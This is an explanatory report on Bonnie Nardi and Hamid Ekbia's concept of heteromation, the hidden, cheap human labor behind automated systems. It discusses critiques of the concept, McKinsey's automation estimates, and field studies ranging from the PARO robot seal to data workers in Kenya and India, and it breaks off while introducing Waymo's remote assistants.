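# Bonnie Nardi's heteromation critique of automation and job-loss narratives

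## What Nardi and Ekbia mean by heteromation

Heteromation means extracting economic value from free or low-cost human labor through computer networks, in systems that cannot work without that labor. The anthropologist Bonnie Nardi and the informatics scholar Hamid Ekbia coined the word as a counterpart to automation, in which a machine takes over a task from people and does it largely unaided. A shopper who scans groceries at a self-checkout does heteromated labor in their sense. So does someone who labels images online for very low pay or writes a restaurant review that brings visitors to a company's website.

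Nardi and Ekbia use the term "heteromation" to challenge two familiar accounts of how machines affect work. In the optimistic account, automation raises productivity and frees people for better jobs or more leisure. In the job-loss account, it will leave large numbers of people without work. In *Keynes's Grandchildren and Marx's Gig Workers*, Ekbia and Nardi (2019) point out that this debate is old and argue that both sides overlook the people who already work for and around machines for little or no money.

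Nardi worked in the Department of Informatics at the University of California, Irvine, and studied human-computer interaction, or how people use computers. Nardi had published on related subjects well before the word "heteromation" existed, including a 1998 journal issue on invisible work, *My Life as a Night Elf Priest* (2010), an ethnography of the online game World of Warcraft, and papers on players who write software for the game and who owns that software. Nardi also helped bring activity theory into computing research. This school of psychology began in Russia in the 1920s and treats thinking as something people do with tools and with one another, so its followers tend to study a machine together with the people around it. Ekbia was a professor of informatics, cognitive science and international studies at Indiana University, Bloomington, and had already written a critical book on artificial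 intelligence, *Artificial Dreams* (2008).

### From a type of system to a way of accumulating capital

The first paper on heteromation came out in June 2014 in the online journal First Monday. According to *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, a summary from the Institute for the Future of Work, Nardi and Ekbia described a shift from automation, whose designers tried to keep people out at nearly every point, to heteromation, which pushes critical tasks onto end users as "indispensable mediators". This brings the people whom automation drove out back into the system, on terms that disrupt the usual ways of rewarding work.

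A year later they applied the idea to robotics, with Selma Šabanović of Indiana University. *On the Margins of the Machine* (Ekbia, Nardi and Šabanović 2015) still defined heteromation as a class of computer systems, but the three also insisted that a person helping a robot is in a labor relation, not just a practical partnership with a machine. They took "labor" roughly from Marx, who held that owners under capitalism get more value from work than they pay the worker for it. By the end of that year, Ekbia and Nardi (2015) were describing invisible or poorly rewarded contributions to computer systems as an increasingly common labor relation in their own right, in *The Political Economy of Computing*.

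Ekbia and Nardi's *Heteromation, and other stories of computing and capitalism* (MIT Press, 2017) completed the shift. The publisher's description, as listed by Penguin Random House, presents heteromation as the extraction of value from cheap or free labor in computer networks, and as a new logic of capital accumulation. Ekbia and Nardi devote a chapter to rival explanations of how capitalists build up wealth, such as innovation, surplus value, networking and persuasion, and end it with their own explanation.

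Nardi (2017) put the contrast with automation most briefly in the slides for *Why I Haven’t Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb*, a talk to anthropologists that December. The slides describe automation as "machine gives labor" and heteromation as "machine takes labor". A factory robot does work that a person would otherwise have to do. A game like World of Warcraft takes work from its players, who recruit and train other players, write guides and keep order. Nardi was speaking about technologies people love. The book also covers microwork, the very small paid tasks handed out on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, but the contrast fits microwork less well.

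The 2014 and 2017 definitions differ slightly in what they cover. The 2014 version suggests a test of whether the system would still work without the people. Under the 2017 version, what matters is who profits. A citizen-science project, in which volunteers collect or sort data for researchers, fails without its volunteers, but it need not have an owner who makes money from them. An opposite example comes from a US lawsuit against Google, which Berg (2017) describes in *Heteromation, and other stories of computing and capitalism*, a review of the book. The suit concerned the distorted images that websites ask visitors to type out. The plaintiff, Gabriela Rojas-Lozano, alleged that the second image did nothing for security and only got visitors to transcribe material for Google. If so, Google profited from work that the login check didn't need. The definition at the head of this section requires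 both tests, which makes the term narrower and more useful.

It is still unclear which jobs count as heteromated. In *From Form to Content*, Ekbia and Nardi (2018) include Uber's drivers, because the drivers supply the car, carry the risk and get no benefits, while the company supplies the algorithm. They exclude work at coffee bars, fast-food restaurants and Walmart, even though they cite an average nonmanager wage of $9.43 an hour at Starbucks. Low pay alone is therefore not enough. But the article also seems to include Amazon's warehouse employees, who earn a wage just as Walmart's do. Ekbia and Nardi give no rule for distinguishing these cases.

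The logic may not be new, either. Lilly Irani, who has studied Mechanical Turk at length, sees heteromation as one example of something wider. Irani (2021), in *What is digital labor and how does it change us*, compares it with the trade in matsutake mushrooms, where merchants profit from hobbyists' weekends in burnt forests without having to organize or sustain that activity. On that reading, computer networks give businesses a very efficient way to continue an old practice. Others have since adopted the term. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial intelligence as heteromation* (2025), David Nemer and André Sobal now apply it to AI systems, which they describe as "dependent on human labor". This extension is theirs, and Nardi is not on record as sharing it.

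### Five kinds of labor

The book sorts heteromated labor by what the person contributes.

- Communicative labor: posting on social media, which gives the company material to show other users and data with which to aim advertising.
- Cognitive labor: scanning one's own groceries, or doing microwork.
- Creative labor: writing a "mod", an add-on that changes or improves a video game, and giving it away.
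- Emotional labor: coaxing a nursing-home resident to play with a robotic pet, a task that often disappears inside a paid job.
- Organizing labor: reviewing a product, which helps other customers choose and saves a company some of the cost of checking quality.

Companies gain from these in different ways. Some sell what people produce or the attention it attracts. Others save a wage, since much of this work used to be somebody's job, as Nardi and Ekbia (2017) observe in *Automation and Heteromation*. Much of the rest is new work that was never paid, such as answering strangers' questions on a forum. Companies also save on management. Ekbia and colleagues give the example of the Tribunal in the game League of Legends, where customers did much of the company's disciplinary work by reporting and judging one another's bad behavior, and an algorithm then settled the punishment.

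World of Warcraft is the case Nardi knew best from the inside. In Nardi's account, its modders are a skilled workforce that costs the company nothing, and their add-ons also test the market for ideas the company might later adopt. Nardi cited this alongside the business's $5 billion in annual revenue and 5,000 employees. A million dollars per employee is striking, but the figure doesn't show how much of that revenue the players are responsible for. Software is cheap to copy, so a successful game could earn a great deal per employee even if nobody wrote a mod.

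### A promise, a shortfall and people to fill it

Ekbia and colleagues describe a four-step pattern by which a system comes to depend on labor like this. They had seen it in other areas of computing and feared it would recur in robotics. First, somebody introduces an innovation and promises that it will automate an activity and reduce people's work. Second, the technology turns out not to be good enough. Third, the system takes in people as users, customers, participants or cheap workers to fill the gap. Fourth, nobody acknowledges or rewards what they do.

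The book's chapter on emotional labor illustrates every step of the pattern with an example that Irani retells. Banks in Brazil reach customers far from the cities through "self-service" kiosks in shops and offices. Many customers can't use the kiosks on their own, so shop owners and internet-café workers translate their requests into operations the machine accepts, make repairs, and end up giving advice on much besides banking. The bank gives them no share of what it earns from this work.

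Other cases fit this pattern less well. Yelp relied on the public's reviews from the start, rather than turning to them after failing to automate restaurant reviewing. The same is true of most social media, which relied on users' contributions from the start. The pattern therefore explains one way companies come to use heteromated labor, probably the one most relevant to robots and AI, but it is not part of the definition.

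The remedies Ekbia and colleagues prefer include higher wages for people who make such machines work and public support for care at home, for which they cite French law. They do not conclude that people should keep the machines out of their lives, and they reject as nostalgic the proposal to confine robots to tasks that humans cannot or will not do. They also object to tiny payments for each contribution, because these add up to very little and leave the existing rules in place.

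Many roboticists already design for "mixed autonomy" rather than full autonomy. The robot does what it can alone, and a person handles particular tasks known in advance, such as identifying an image or getting past a difficult obstacle. Ekbia and colleagues call the difference between this and heteromation subtle but critical. A heteromated system needs human mediation all the time, so it is never actually autonomous. Their example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its makers sell it as autonomous, but studies of real homes found owners moving furniture, clearing the floor, putting up barriers and rescuing the device when it got stuck.

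The distinction matters in practice because when a robot asks for help with a listed task, its designers know that the help exists, and somebody can count it and put a price on it. Nobody counts the chairs moved out of a Roomba's way. But whether a machine is "never autonomous" depends heavily on how one describes its job. A Roomba can cross an open floor without help, but it needs a person's help to keep a furnished house clean. If the job is described broadly enough, every tool needs human mediation, even a hammer. The economic half of the definition keeps heteromation from covering all technology. The Roomba is an awkward example of that half, since the person who moves the chairs also gets the clean floor.

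### Why people take part

Ekbia and colleagues list several satisfactions that keep people doing work that pays badly or not at all. People get small doses of recognition through likes, follows and endorsements. Games are absorbing, and fitness trackers offer the prospect of a stronger body. Altruism matters too, and Brazil's kiosk helpers speak of civic duty and their ties to the people they serve. These rewards can be compelling enough to hide the fact that people are working. Designers can also build the appeal into the machine. The researcher Cynthia Breazeal gave the robot Kismet the looks and cues of an infant so that people would be patient with it and interact in ways its limited abilities could handle.

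Other people have less choice. Many workers on Mechanical Turk need the money for basic living expenses, and care staff look after a robot because it has become part of their job. Nardi and Ekbia divide participants into those "seduced" into heteromated labor, by games and social media for instance, and those "forced" into it, by self-service or by sites like Academia.edu that users have to go through to get something they need. Both words carry a judgment, and a player who enjoys writing a guide to a favorite game might disagree that they were seduced.

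Irani thinks the book overemphasizes emotional satisfaction. As a counterexample, Irani cites the media scholar Lisa Nakamura, who described Black women on Twitter reporting the harassment aimed at them. Their reports help moderate the platform, but the women aren't paid and don't do it for pleasure. More broadly, Irani criticizes Nardi and Ekbia for overlooking research on race and gender, which might explain whose work companies come to treat as free.

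### Four claims to keep apart

Nardi and Ekbia tend to make their case all at once. It contains at least four claims, and the division is the report's own, not theirs:

1. Human labor in these systems is indispensable.
2. It is hidden.
3. It is underpaid.
4. It draws back in people whom automation pushed out.

Each can be true while the others are false. Ekbia and colleagues note that the engineers and students who build a robot are invisible when it performs in a demonstration. Many of them still draw a salary. An Uber driver is visible to the passenger but may earn too little. A reviewer with a steady office job does unpaid work that Yelp depends on, though no machine has displaced that reviewer from a job.

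The claims also need different evidence. To test whether people are indispensable, researchers have to see what happens without them, and the answer can change as machines improve. Ekbia and Nardi themselves reported in 2018, for example, that Uber planned to replace its drivers with automated vehicles. Finding out whether labor is hidden requires comparing what people do with what companies and researchers report. Calling people underpaid requires a standard for fair pay, and the result depends heavily on whether a free search engine or an enjoyable game counts as part of the pay. The claim that people are drawn back in is the hardest to check. It could mean only that people in general have returned to work that machines were supposed to take over. If it means that the same people who lost jobs to machines now work for little inside computer systems, researchers have to follow those people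 from the old job to the new work.

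## The argument against both the optimistic and the job-loss accounts

People were predicting the end of work long before AI. According to Fleming's summary in *Robots and Organization Studies* (2018), the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast in 1930 that machines would abolish work within two generations. That forecast can support either of the accounts Nardi and Ekbia criticize, because the end of work would mean leisure if everyone got a share of what the machines produce, but poverty if a job were the only way to get an income.

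Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee revived the forecast in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). According to Fleming, they argued that the machines of the steam and electrical era mainly affected manual labor, while digital machines can also take over cognitive and non-routine work. The usual answer to fears about job losses is that new jobs appear elsewhere in the economy. Liu (2025) gives an example from the early Industrial Revolution in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, when cheaper clothes opened new markets and factory employment grew. Brynjolfsson and McAfee doubted that this would keep happening at a time of low growth and low demand. Fleming gives the example of news-writing robots, which don't increase demand for news.

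In 2017, US Treasury Secretary Steve Mnuchin dismissed the replacement of American workers by AI as something for the distant future. Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, compared this view to creationism in biology. Nardi and Ekbia, writing about the dispute that year, thought it focused on the wrong question. They wanted economists to ask whether people's contributions and needs were at the center of economic policy, rather than whether AI was imminent. But timing matters even for their question, because a government that expects millions of layoffs within five years has to prepare differently from one that expects them in fifty.

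In their 2019 article on Keynes and Marx, Ekbia and Nardi place the dispute between optimists and those who predict job loss within the broader history of capitalism, as the latest round of an old debate that has its own omissions. A long-standing fear may still be correct, but its age is a reason to ask what earlier forecasters failed to count.

### McKinsey's estimate and the work outside it

In *Harnessing automation for a future that works*, the McKinsey Global Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, estimated the "automation potential" of each occupational category. Its analysts divided human abilities into five groups: sensory perception, cognitive, natural language processing, social and emotional, and physical. They judged which of these abilities machines could already supply, using only "currently demonstrated technology". By Nardi and Ekbia's account, machines could do at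 least 30% of the activities in about 60% of occupations. Sewing machine operators scored 100%, psychiatrists and legislators scored almost zero, and most occupations fell in between.

The 60% figure is less alarming than it sounds, since an occupation can meet the threshold and still leave people with 70% of its activities. It also describes what machines could do, not what employers will pay for. Fleming's summary of McKinsey's 2017 research, that around half of current jobs in the UK and US could be automated in the near future, sounds far more drastic. People can easily mistake a share of activities for a share of jobs.

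Nardi and Ekbia call the McKinsey report thorough and don't dispute its percentages. They object that it overlooks a range of work people already do to support machines. McKinsey ended by reassuring readers that human workers would still be needed, because the productivity gains would come only "if people work alongside machines". Nardi and Ekbia answer that people already do this, "but they are not getting paid for it, or not very much". They call the contest between AI and people a false battle, because people are still working, though the terms of their work are changing.

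This reply uses McKinsey's phrase in a different sense. McKinsey was writing about the workforce, while Nardi and Ekbia also include shoppers, gamers and people who write reviews. Still, they have found a gap in the method, because an estimate built from occupations covers only work that belongs to somebody's job. When a supermarket replaces cashiers with self-checkouts, the machine adds up the bill and takes the money, but the shopper does the scanning. Such an estimate treats all of this as cashiers' work that has gone to a machine. It can therefore be right about how many cashiers lose their jobs and still exaggerate how much of their work the machine does.

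Nardi and Ekbia's five kinds of labor overlap with McKinsey's five capabilities less closely than the two writers suggest. McKinsey lists physical and sensory abilities, which have no counterpart among the book's categories, although scanning groceries requires both.

### Shedding workers and needing them

Nardi and Ekbia accept that machines cost people their jobs. The 2014 paper, as the Institute for the Future of Work summarizes it, starts from the large population that automation has "driven out". The robotics paper accepts Brynjolfsson and McAfee's earlier claim that machines are undeniably replacing human jobs. Ekbia and colleagues add that unemployment can lead to increasingly insecure work even in Germany, despite its strong safety net, and they cite research linking such conditions to depression and anxiety. In *Social Inequality and HCI*, a 2016 paper for researchers in human-computer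 interaction, Ekbia and Nardi list jobs lost to automation alongside microwork and short-term contracts. Two years later, they warned that taxi and truck drivers might lose their livelihoods to automated vehicles.

That warning comes from *From Form to Content*, which also concedes a good deal to the optimists. Earlier machines, from the Jacquard loom to the numerically controlled tools of aircraft factories, automated the form of a work process. Ekbia and Nardi argue that automation combined with algorithms now reaches its content, including tasks that until recently only a human mind could do. These systems monitor people or things, mine the data for patterns, assign each case to a category, and use the categories to manipulate behavior. One of their examples is software that looks for new uses for existing drugs. It can cut the usual 13 to 15 years of development by about half, and the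 usual $2–3 billion cost to roughly a tenth. They accept that this works relatively well, so their dispute with the optimists is mostly about who gains, which they suspect will be businesses rather than patients.

Paid workers compete with unpaid contributors as well as with machines. In their 2015 article on political economy, Ekbia and Nardi argue that free contributions displace people who used to earn money for the same thing, such as creative workers whose worth falls as others give content away. Neither the optimistic nor the job-loss account explains this well, because people still do the work but no longer make a living from it.

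The 2018 essay quotes the philosopher George Caffentzis, who sees a "permanent contradiction" between capitalists' desire to eliminate recalcitrant, demanding workers from production and their desire to exploit the largest possible mass of workers. Uber had both desires, since it relied on a great many drivers while planning to replace them. Heteromated labor comes close to satisfying both, because a game company or review site can profit from millions of people, few of whom are in a position to demand anything. Ekbia and Nardi leave open how long such arrangements can last.

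League of Legends players have already experienced a small version of what Uber planned. According to Nardi, the game's Tribunal collected players' judgments of one another's behavior for three years, and an automated system took over once the norms were established. Many players want the Tribunal back because they think the automated system doesn't understand the context of play. They may well be right, but the game continued without them as judges. People whose work is essential to a system for a few years can help make themselves replaceable.

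Caffentzis's contradiction is most persuasive to readers who accept Marx's premise that profit comes from labor. Fleming reaches a similar conclusion without that premise. In Fleming's account of "bounded automation", whether an organization uses a machine never depends only on what the machine can do. It also depends on the price of labor, power relations within organizations, and the nature of the task. The starkest example is Devi Lal, who cleared blocked sewers in Delhi by diving into them for £3.50 a day. London and Oslo mostly use automated spray systems for this work, but in Delhi a diver costs less. Fleming expects that robots won't clean houses in rich countries for the same reason.

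On this view, automation is likely to lead to more bad jobs rather than no jobs. Fleming points out that in March 2017 UK unemployment was at its lowest since 1975, while the number of people in England with precarious jobs had risen from 5.3 million in 2006 to around 7.1 million. Ekbia and Nardi make the same observation about the United States, where unemployment was historically low but many jobs were poorly paid and unstable. This evidence covers computerization up to 2018, and Fleming's reasoning implies that the pattern could change, because low wages protect fewer jobs as machines get cheaper or more capable.

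Liu finds the same disagreement in the nineteenth century. David Ricardo at first thought machinery would benefit landlords, capitalists and workers alike. He later concluded that it could raise a country's net income, meaning profits and rents, without raising its gross income, which also includes wages. Owners could then prosper while workers went without jobs. Marx agreed that displaced individuals might never find new work, but thought mass unemployment unlikely under capitalism, because profit depends on wage labor, which the unemployed supply cheaply. Liu concludes that AI can require a lot of human labor while its owners keep trying to cut their labor costs, a useful correction to both the optimistic and the job-loss accounts that doesn't depend on the concept of heteromation.

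### Enjoyment, free services and lost wages

Reviewers of the 2017 book disagree about how fair it is. Blunden (2017) praises Ekbia and Nardi for avoiding both technological utopianism and conspiracy theories, and describes heteromation as harnessing people's creativity for private profit while giving it powerful new outlets. O'Hara, in *Pity the Poor Engineer*, calls the book beautifully written and would recommend it as an introduction to the web, but thinks it never gives companies the benefit of the doubt.

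O'Hara's best example is the robot vacuum cleaner. Ekbia and Nardi count preparing a room for a Roomba as heteromated labor. O'Hara replies that people also tidy up before a human cleaner comes, because a tidy place is easier to clean, and nobody says that the cleaner is exploiting them. This is a good argument against treating every small effort around a machine as an injustice. It is a weaker argument against the claim that the machine depends on people, because human cleaners also need some help but, unlike the Roomba, aren't advertised as autonomous.

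Much online work is also fun, and O'Hara asks how anyone could regulate the exploitation without stopping the fun. Nardi concedes part of this. Modders don't see their unpaid work as exploitative and treat it as a badge of honor when a company adopts a mod. She objects that the company alone decides what happens to mods, however valuable the mods are to the company, and that young people who spend their time in such games get used to working without any say. This moves her argument from pay to control, where it is stronger. Work can be enjoyable and still be labor, as many paid jobs are, but if people enjoy it enough to do it happily for nothing, the case for back wages looks weak.

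Ekbia and Nardi responded in 2015 to the objection that people get a free service in return for their labor. They argued that celebratory accounts of online participation focus too narrowly on short-term emotional rewards, and that over a longer period people get less and less for their own labor. This reply applies better to a writer who used to sell articles than to a hobbyist who never planned to sell anything. The definition of "labor" doesn't settle the matter either, because Ekbia and colleagues acknowledge that the word has varied meanings and say they restrict it for the purposes of their argument.

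Two American lawsuits illustrate a more specific complaint. Berg describes a case in which Yelp reviewers claimed the minimum wage for the time they spent writing. Gabriela Rojas-Lozano's suit over Google's distorted images included a different charge, that Google hadn't told users it was profiting from their effort. Restaurant reviewers know they are writing reviews and can decide whether the pleasure is worth the time, but people can't make that decision about work they don't know they are doing.

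O'Hara also suspects that nothing could count against the book's larger story, in which capitalism is always bad and adapts to every liberating possibility by doing more bad things, more sneakily. The division of participants into "seduced" and "forced" has the same weakness, because it counts people who enjoy the work as seduced and those who don't as forced. O'Hara adds that the book usually portrays consumers as passive victims and never seriously considers that most of them might knowingly prefer the capitalist way of life. Ekbia and Nardi admit that there is "no such reified entity as 'capitalism'", but O'Hara thinks they treat it as one anyway.

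The narrower claims fare better, because evidence could count against them. A self-checkout that recognized every item without the shopper's help would refute the claim that human labor is indispensable to that machine. The thesis that heteromation is a new logic of capital accumulation is much harder to test, since almost any profitable website could be an example. Supporting it would at least require evidence that free and cheap labor accounts for more of companies' profits than it used to.

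The critique is weakest as an answer to someone who has just lost a wage. Suppose a supermarket lays off a cashier and its customers take over the scanning. Nardi and Ekbia can correctly say that the work still requires human labor, but the cashier no longer earns a living from it. Liu makes the problem more general, arguing that if users' activity on digital media counts as work, a decline in wage work will enlarge the unpaid workforce. A job-loss forecaster could accept all of this and still be right about the lost wage, which matters most to the cashier. Nardi and Ekbia see the difficulty. They ask what will become of social security and workers' compensation as secure jobs disappear, and say they don't have answers.

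### Remedies

Ekbia and colleagues reject the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's proposal for tiny payments. Such payments would leave in place rules that, in their view, come from about thirty years of privatization and other market-minded policies. They prefer higher wages, which in a nursing home would come with rewards for staff skilled at making a social robot useful to patients. They also want a full account of what such robots cost, including the electronic waste.

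If Fleming is right, raising pay where cheap labor has discouraged automation gives employers a reason to buy machines. That may be good for sewer divers, but only if they have something else to live on. A guaranteed basic income, which Nardi included in a 2017 list of "good ideas", would meet this need more directly than a wage for heteromated labor. It would help laid-off cashiers as well as unpaid reviewers, and nobody would have to put a price on each review.

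But an income wouldn't give people a say over the systems they contribute to. Nardi and Ekbia ask whether people whose labor supports a company could share in its governance, or at least have simple preferences respected. They complain that Yelp shows its own preferred reviews first unless the user changes a setting every time. In their 2016 paper, they suggest that researchers study employee-owned companies. Employee ownership would still leave out most of the people in their examples, since players and reviewers aren't employees.

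According to Irani, the book's more ambitious last chapter, "Utopias", calls for taking food, housing and care out of the market so that societies can distribute them more fairly. Its proposals include a universal basic income, a culture of repair, more use of data in farming, and automation. Ekbia and Nardi object to reformers who would leave capitalists in control of advanced production, not to the machines themselves. The publisher's description, as listed by Penguin Random House, presents a much tamer plan to bring users more fully into "the prosperity of capitalism".

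The chapter also draws on the philosopher André Gorz, who favored working less and consuming less. O'Hara answers that people seem to want new phones and large cars, and that society already has many unwilling followers of Gorz, who work and buy little and are unhappy because they are unemployed. The comparison isn't quite fair, since those people didn't choose their situation and the chapter would give them a basic income. O'Hara's stronger complaint is that the book doesn't explain how to get from the present system to the one it recommends. Even Blunden, a much friendlier reader, calls the book a good opening to a discussion of "what is to be done?"

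Irani thinks Ekbia and Nardi looked for the road map in the wrong place. The chapter mostly addresses economists and business writers, and neglects social movements already fighting for democratic control of technology. It dismisses indigenous movements as "disconnected" and "doomed". Irani's counterexamples are the protesters at Standing Rock, who used media and environmental reports in a campaign over the route of an oil pipeline, and the Tribal Digital Village, a project in which indigenous communities build their own technology infrastructure. Both are attempts to win the kind of control that Nardi found missing among the modders, rather than wages for online work.

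## Field studies of the people who keep automated systems working

Researchers who watch a machine in everyday use can record who does what around it, and sometimes what happens when nobody helps. Field studies are therefore the best evidence on whether a system needs human labor. They are poor evidence on how common such labor is, because a research team can watch only a few places and tends to choose ones where there is labor to observe.

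In *Discarded Labor* (2021), Spektor, Rodriguez and colleagues studied an airport in the mid-Atlantic United States and a recycling plant in the South that were both introducing AI during the pandemic. Over seven months, they spent 22 hours interviewing eleven people and 14 hours observing. They found that janitors and recycling sorters had to calibrate, maintain and repair the new machines. The team also reviewed 80 American news articles on automation in cleaning and recycling, along with 179 images. Many of the photographs showed executives, or machines with nobody near them. When workers appeared, the framing usually made them look small beside piles of trash, and the articles almost never quoted them. This is good evidence that the work was hidden, at least from newspaper readers. But most of the interviewees were managers and administrators, and two sites can't show how much repair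 work sorters do across the country.

### A robot seal and a self-service bank

PARO is a robot baby seal for people with dementia. Sensors and microphones under its white fur register touch, sound and hugging. Several studies have found that it improves patients' moods, lowers their stress and gets them to interact more with others. Its inventor, Takanori Shibata, wrote in 2012 that PARO "acts autonomously". Five years earlier, he had told an audience in New York that the machine has only a limited number of functions, but that interaction with people can expand them.

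Chang and colleagues (2014), whose study Ekbia and colleagues use as their main evidence, observed what residents of a US nursing home did when PARO, a robotic seal, was in a shared space. Most researchers have measured patients' health after sessions with the robot. Residents in the nursing home rarely started playing with it spontaneously. Some didn't notice the seal, and others hesitated, especially the first time, or were more interested in the television, a puzzle or the people around them. Staff or relatives started most of the successful interactions and encouraged the resident. Staff also had to put the robot away from competing attractions.

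The observers saw PARO both with and without a helper, so their study comes close to testing whether the labor is indispensable. Ekbia and colleagues conclude that PARO is a "canonically heteromated system". The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, since it comes from one nursing home, some residents may have approached the seal unprompted, and first-time hesitation could wear off. It is still a good reason to be careful with the health studies, because if a caregiver has to sit down and coax a resident to stroke the seal, some of the improvement in mood may come from the caregiver's company.

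PARO is a weaker example of underpaid work, because nursing-home staff earn a wage and the robotic seal relieves them of some work once they have got it going. Irani, summarizing the book's chapter, notes that caregivers use it as a respite from interacting with the people in their care. Whether it saves them work overall depends on how long residents stay interested after the caregiver walks away.

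The banking kiosks in Brazil are stronger evidence on pay, since the shop owners and internet-café workers who help customers get no share of what the bank earns. Customers who can't work the machines may lose access to state services as well as banking. Irani compares these "correspondent bankers" to a manager's secretary, who makes sure the intended work gets done when the manager's instructions aren't good enough, though a secretary, unlike them, is on the payroll. Irani also compares them to older people in Italy who provide social services for the state without pay.

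Calling the kiosks "self-service" hides the helpers. How much the bank owes them is harder to say, because a shopkeeper may gain customers from people who come in to use the kiosk. The bank's benefit is clearer. Without the helpers, it would have to hire staff, build a much simpler machine or lose the customers who can't manage alone.

### Data work and content moderation

AI developers depend on data work: labeling, rating, writing and moderating the material used to train and check AI systems. Nemer and Sobral (2025) apply the idea of heteromation to this work, with examples ranging from training self-driving cars to moderating misinformation. They argue that platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Appen organize workers through software while keeping them out of sight. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center quotes, they argue that global inequality and the low value platforms place on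 certain kinds of labor sustain this work, as well as gaps in the technology.

This differs from the four-step pattern in the robotics paper, where companies bring people in because a machine has fallen short. If Nemer and Sobral are right, better models alone won't end data work, because employers will keep finding uses for people who have few better options.

*Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, a 2026 article that also draws on Ekbia and Nardi, describes what the workers do for a chatbot. They help remove harmful material from its training text, write ideal answers to difficult prompts, and rank its answers so that developers can train it toward the ones people prefer. The article also reports on 2022–23 surveys by the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, which found that about 55% of the data workers in India and up to half of those in Kenya had studied science, technology,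 engineering or mathematics. Many had university degrees, but their jobs consisted of repetitive checking and labeling, which paid about $1.10 an hour in Kenya.

Workers at outsourcing companies usually had formal contracts, unlike those on microwork platforms, but these often gave them little protection. Employers could dismiss them arbitrarily or make unexplained deductions from their wages, and in Kenya a job often lasted only as long as a client's project. More than half of the outsourcing workers in India had no social security coverage. Data workers in both countries averaged over 40 hours a week, often with night shifts. Some content moderators had to complete a task every 50 seconds, and moderators in Kenya have reported chronic insomnia and panic attacks. Confidentiality agreements could stop them from seeing doctors the company hadn't approved.

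More recent fieldwork gets closer to the workers but has its own limits. *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025) draws on eight months of observation and interviews at seven sites in Dhaka and Jashore, Bangladesh, with people who label images, clean data and moderate content. The researchers found participants through flyers, training centers, an NGO and personal referrals, and accepted only people with at least six months' experience. That requirement is a sensible way to find people who know the work, but it excludes anyone who quit after a month. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed data workers in Kenya through a messaging channel run by a workers' collective, and people who join a collective may well have more complaints than those who don't.

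Pidoux, Kypraiou and colleagues (2025), who include several members of the African Content Moderators Union, report in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* that moderation and labeling have shifted to the Global South, particularly Africa, where people do the work under precarious conditions. GIZ, the German development agency, describes data workers and moderators as "largely hidden" in *Engineered precarities* (2026). Most people who use a chatbot never hear of these workers, but their employers and unions know who they are.

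Greater visibility wouldn't necessarily help them, either. Riek and Irani (2025), in *The Future Is Rosie?*, repeat a warning from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman that managers who notice hidden work may start to monitor and control it more closely. Moderators working to a 50-second limit are already closely monitored and controlled, and they need better terms of work. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier research, several industry teams have experimented with revised pay, mental health support and better communication between engineers and annotators.

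### Whose work goes unnoticed

Irani credits the 2017 book with showing that companies treat certain human abilities as free to use, but objects that it neglects research on race and gender that could explain whose abilities these are. Irani argues that companies and engineers tend to describe tasks as tedious or machine-like when women or racial minorities do them, which makes it easier to pay little for the work and leave it unacknowledged. Mechanical Turk revived an arrangement from early computing, when scientists became national treasures while the human "computers" who did their calculations were seen as mere translators. Irani also cites Lisa Nakamura's research on Navajo women in early electronics manufacturing as evidence that technology companies drew on people's cultural and emotional capacities well before heteromation.

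Ekbia and Nardi explain how companies profit from cheap labor and why people agree to provide it, but their definition gives no reason to expect one group to do this work more than another. Riek and Irani add that gender, race and class affect whether people notice the work, so managers can sincerely believe that a system runs itself.

The surveys in India and Kenya suggest that the link between gender and formal contracts depends on the country. Women were less likely than men to have formal contracts in India, but more likely in Kenya.

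### Whether the work lasts

A field study describes a system at one point. The studies of PARO and the kiosks show that human work persisted while the researchers were there, and data work persists on a large scale. In other cases the work has ended, moved to harder tasks or shrunk relative to the system's output.

The clearest example of such work ending is Foldit, an online game that the 2014 paper's abstract, as posted by IFOW, lists alongside Mechanical Turk and League of Legends. Foldit's players manipulated proteins on a screen to work out their three-dimensional structures, a task at which people could then beat the available software. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments, and DeepMind later released predictions for some 200 million proteins. Scientists no longer needed players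 to find the structures of most proteins. Players had already begun designing new proteins, and they continued to do so with AlphaFold available to check their designs.

Foldit shows that human labor can be indispensable for years and then stop being so. AlphaFold replaced the players, but it learned from structures that mostly paid laboratory scientists had worked out over decades. Foldit's players never depended on the game for a living, so the loss of their task is weak evidence of what happens to a data worker who needs the income.

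Mechanical Turk also began because AI fell short. Amazon's engineers tried to automate the search for duplicate product pages on its website but called the problem "insurmountable". According to Irani (2015), in *The cultural work of microwork*, they then built a site where people around the world could check the pages for a small payment each, and Amazon opened it to other employers. One of these, the robotics company Willow Garage, used the workers to help its "autonomous" robots clean houses until AI could recognize everyday objects. Irani calls such labor a stopgap, which implies that it could end once the software improves.

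Models have since taken on some of this work. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which includes interviews with ten people about their annotation projects, lists AI as a possible annotator alongside experts, trained annotators and crowdworkers. That shows how ordinary the practice has become among researchers, but it remains unclear how much of the labeling on Mechanical Turk is now done by models. Even a known figure would be hard to interpret. *From Workers to Oracles* describes active learning, in which workers label the examples that a model is least certain about. People can then do a smaller share of the labeling while the examples left to them get harder. If developers use the savings to process more data, the total amount of human work might not fall.

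Developers are more likely to need experts for harder examples. Doctors check AI's readings of medical scans, and data scientists tune and correct models. Their labor may be as indispensable as a data worker's, but most of them are well paid. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes well-paid professionals as a small fraction of the AI workforce, with underpaid platform workers doing most of the labor. Even so, the experts' example shows that work isn't exploitative simply because a system depends on it.

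### Driverless cars and their remote assistants

Waymo's driverless taxis are the best recent test, because the company has published some figures and a power failure showed what happens when remote staff can't keep up. A Waymo car drives itself, but its software can send a question to a remote assistant, who might check whether a passenger has left the car dirty or suggest a way around an obstacle. The software can accept or reject the advice.

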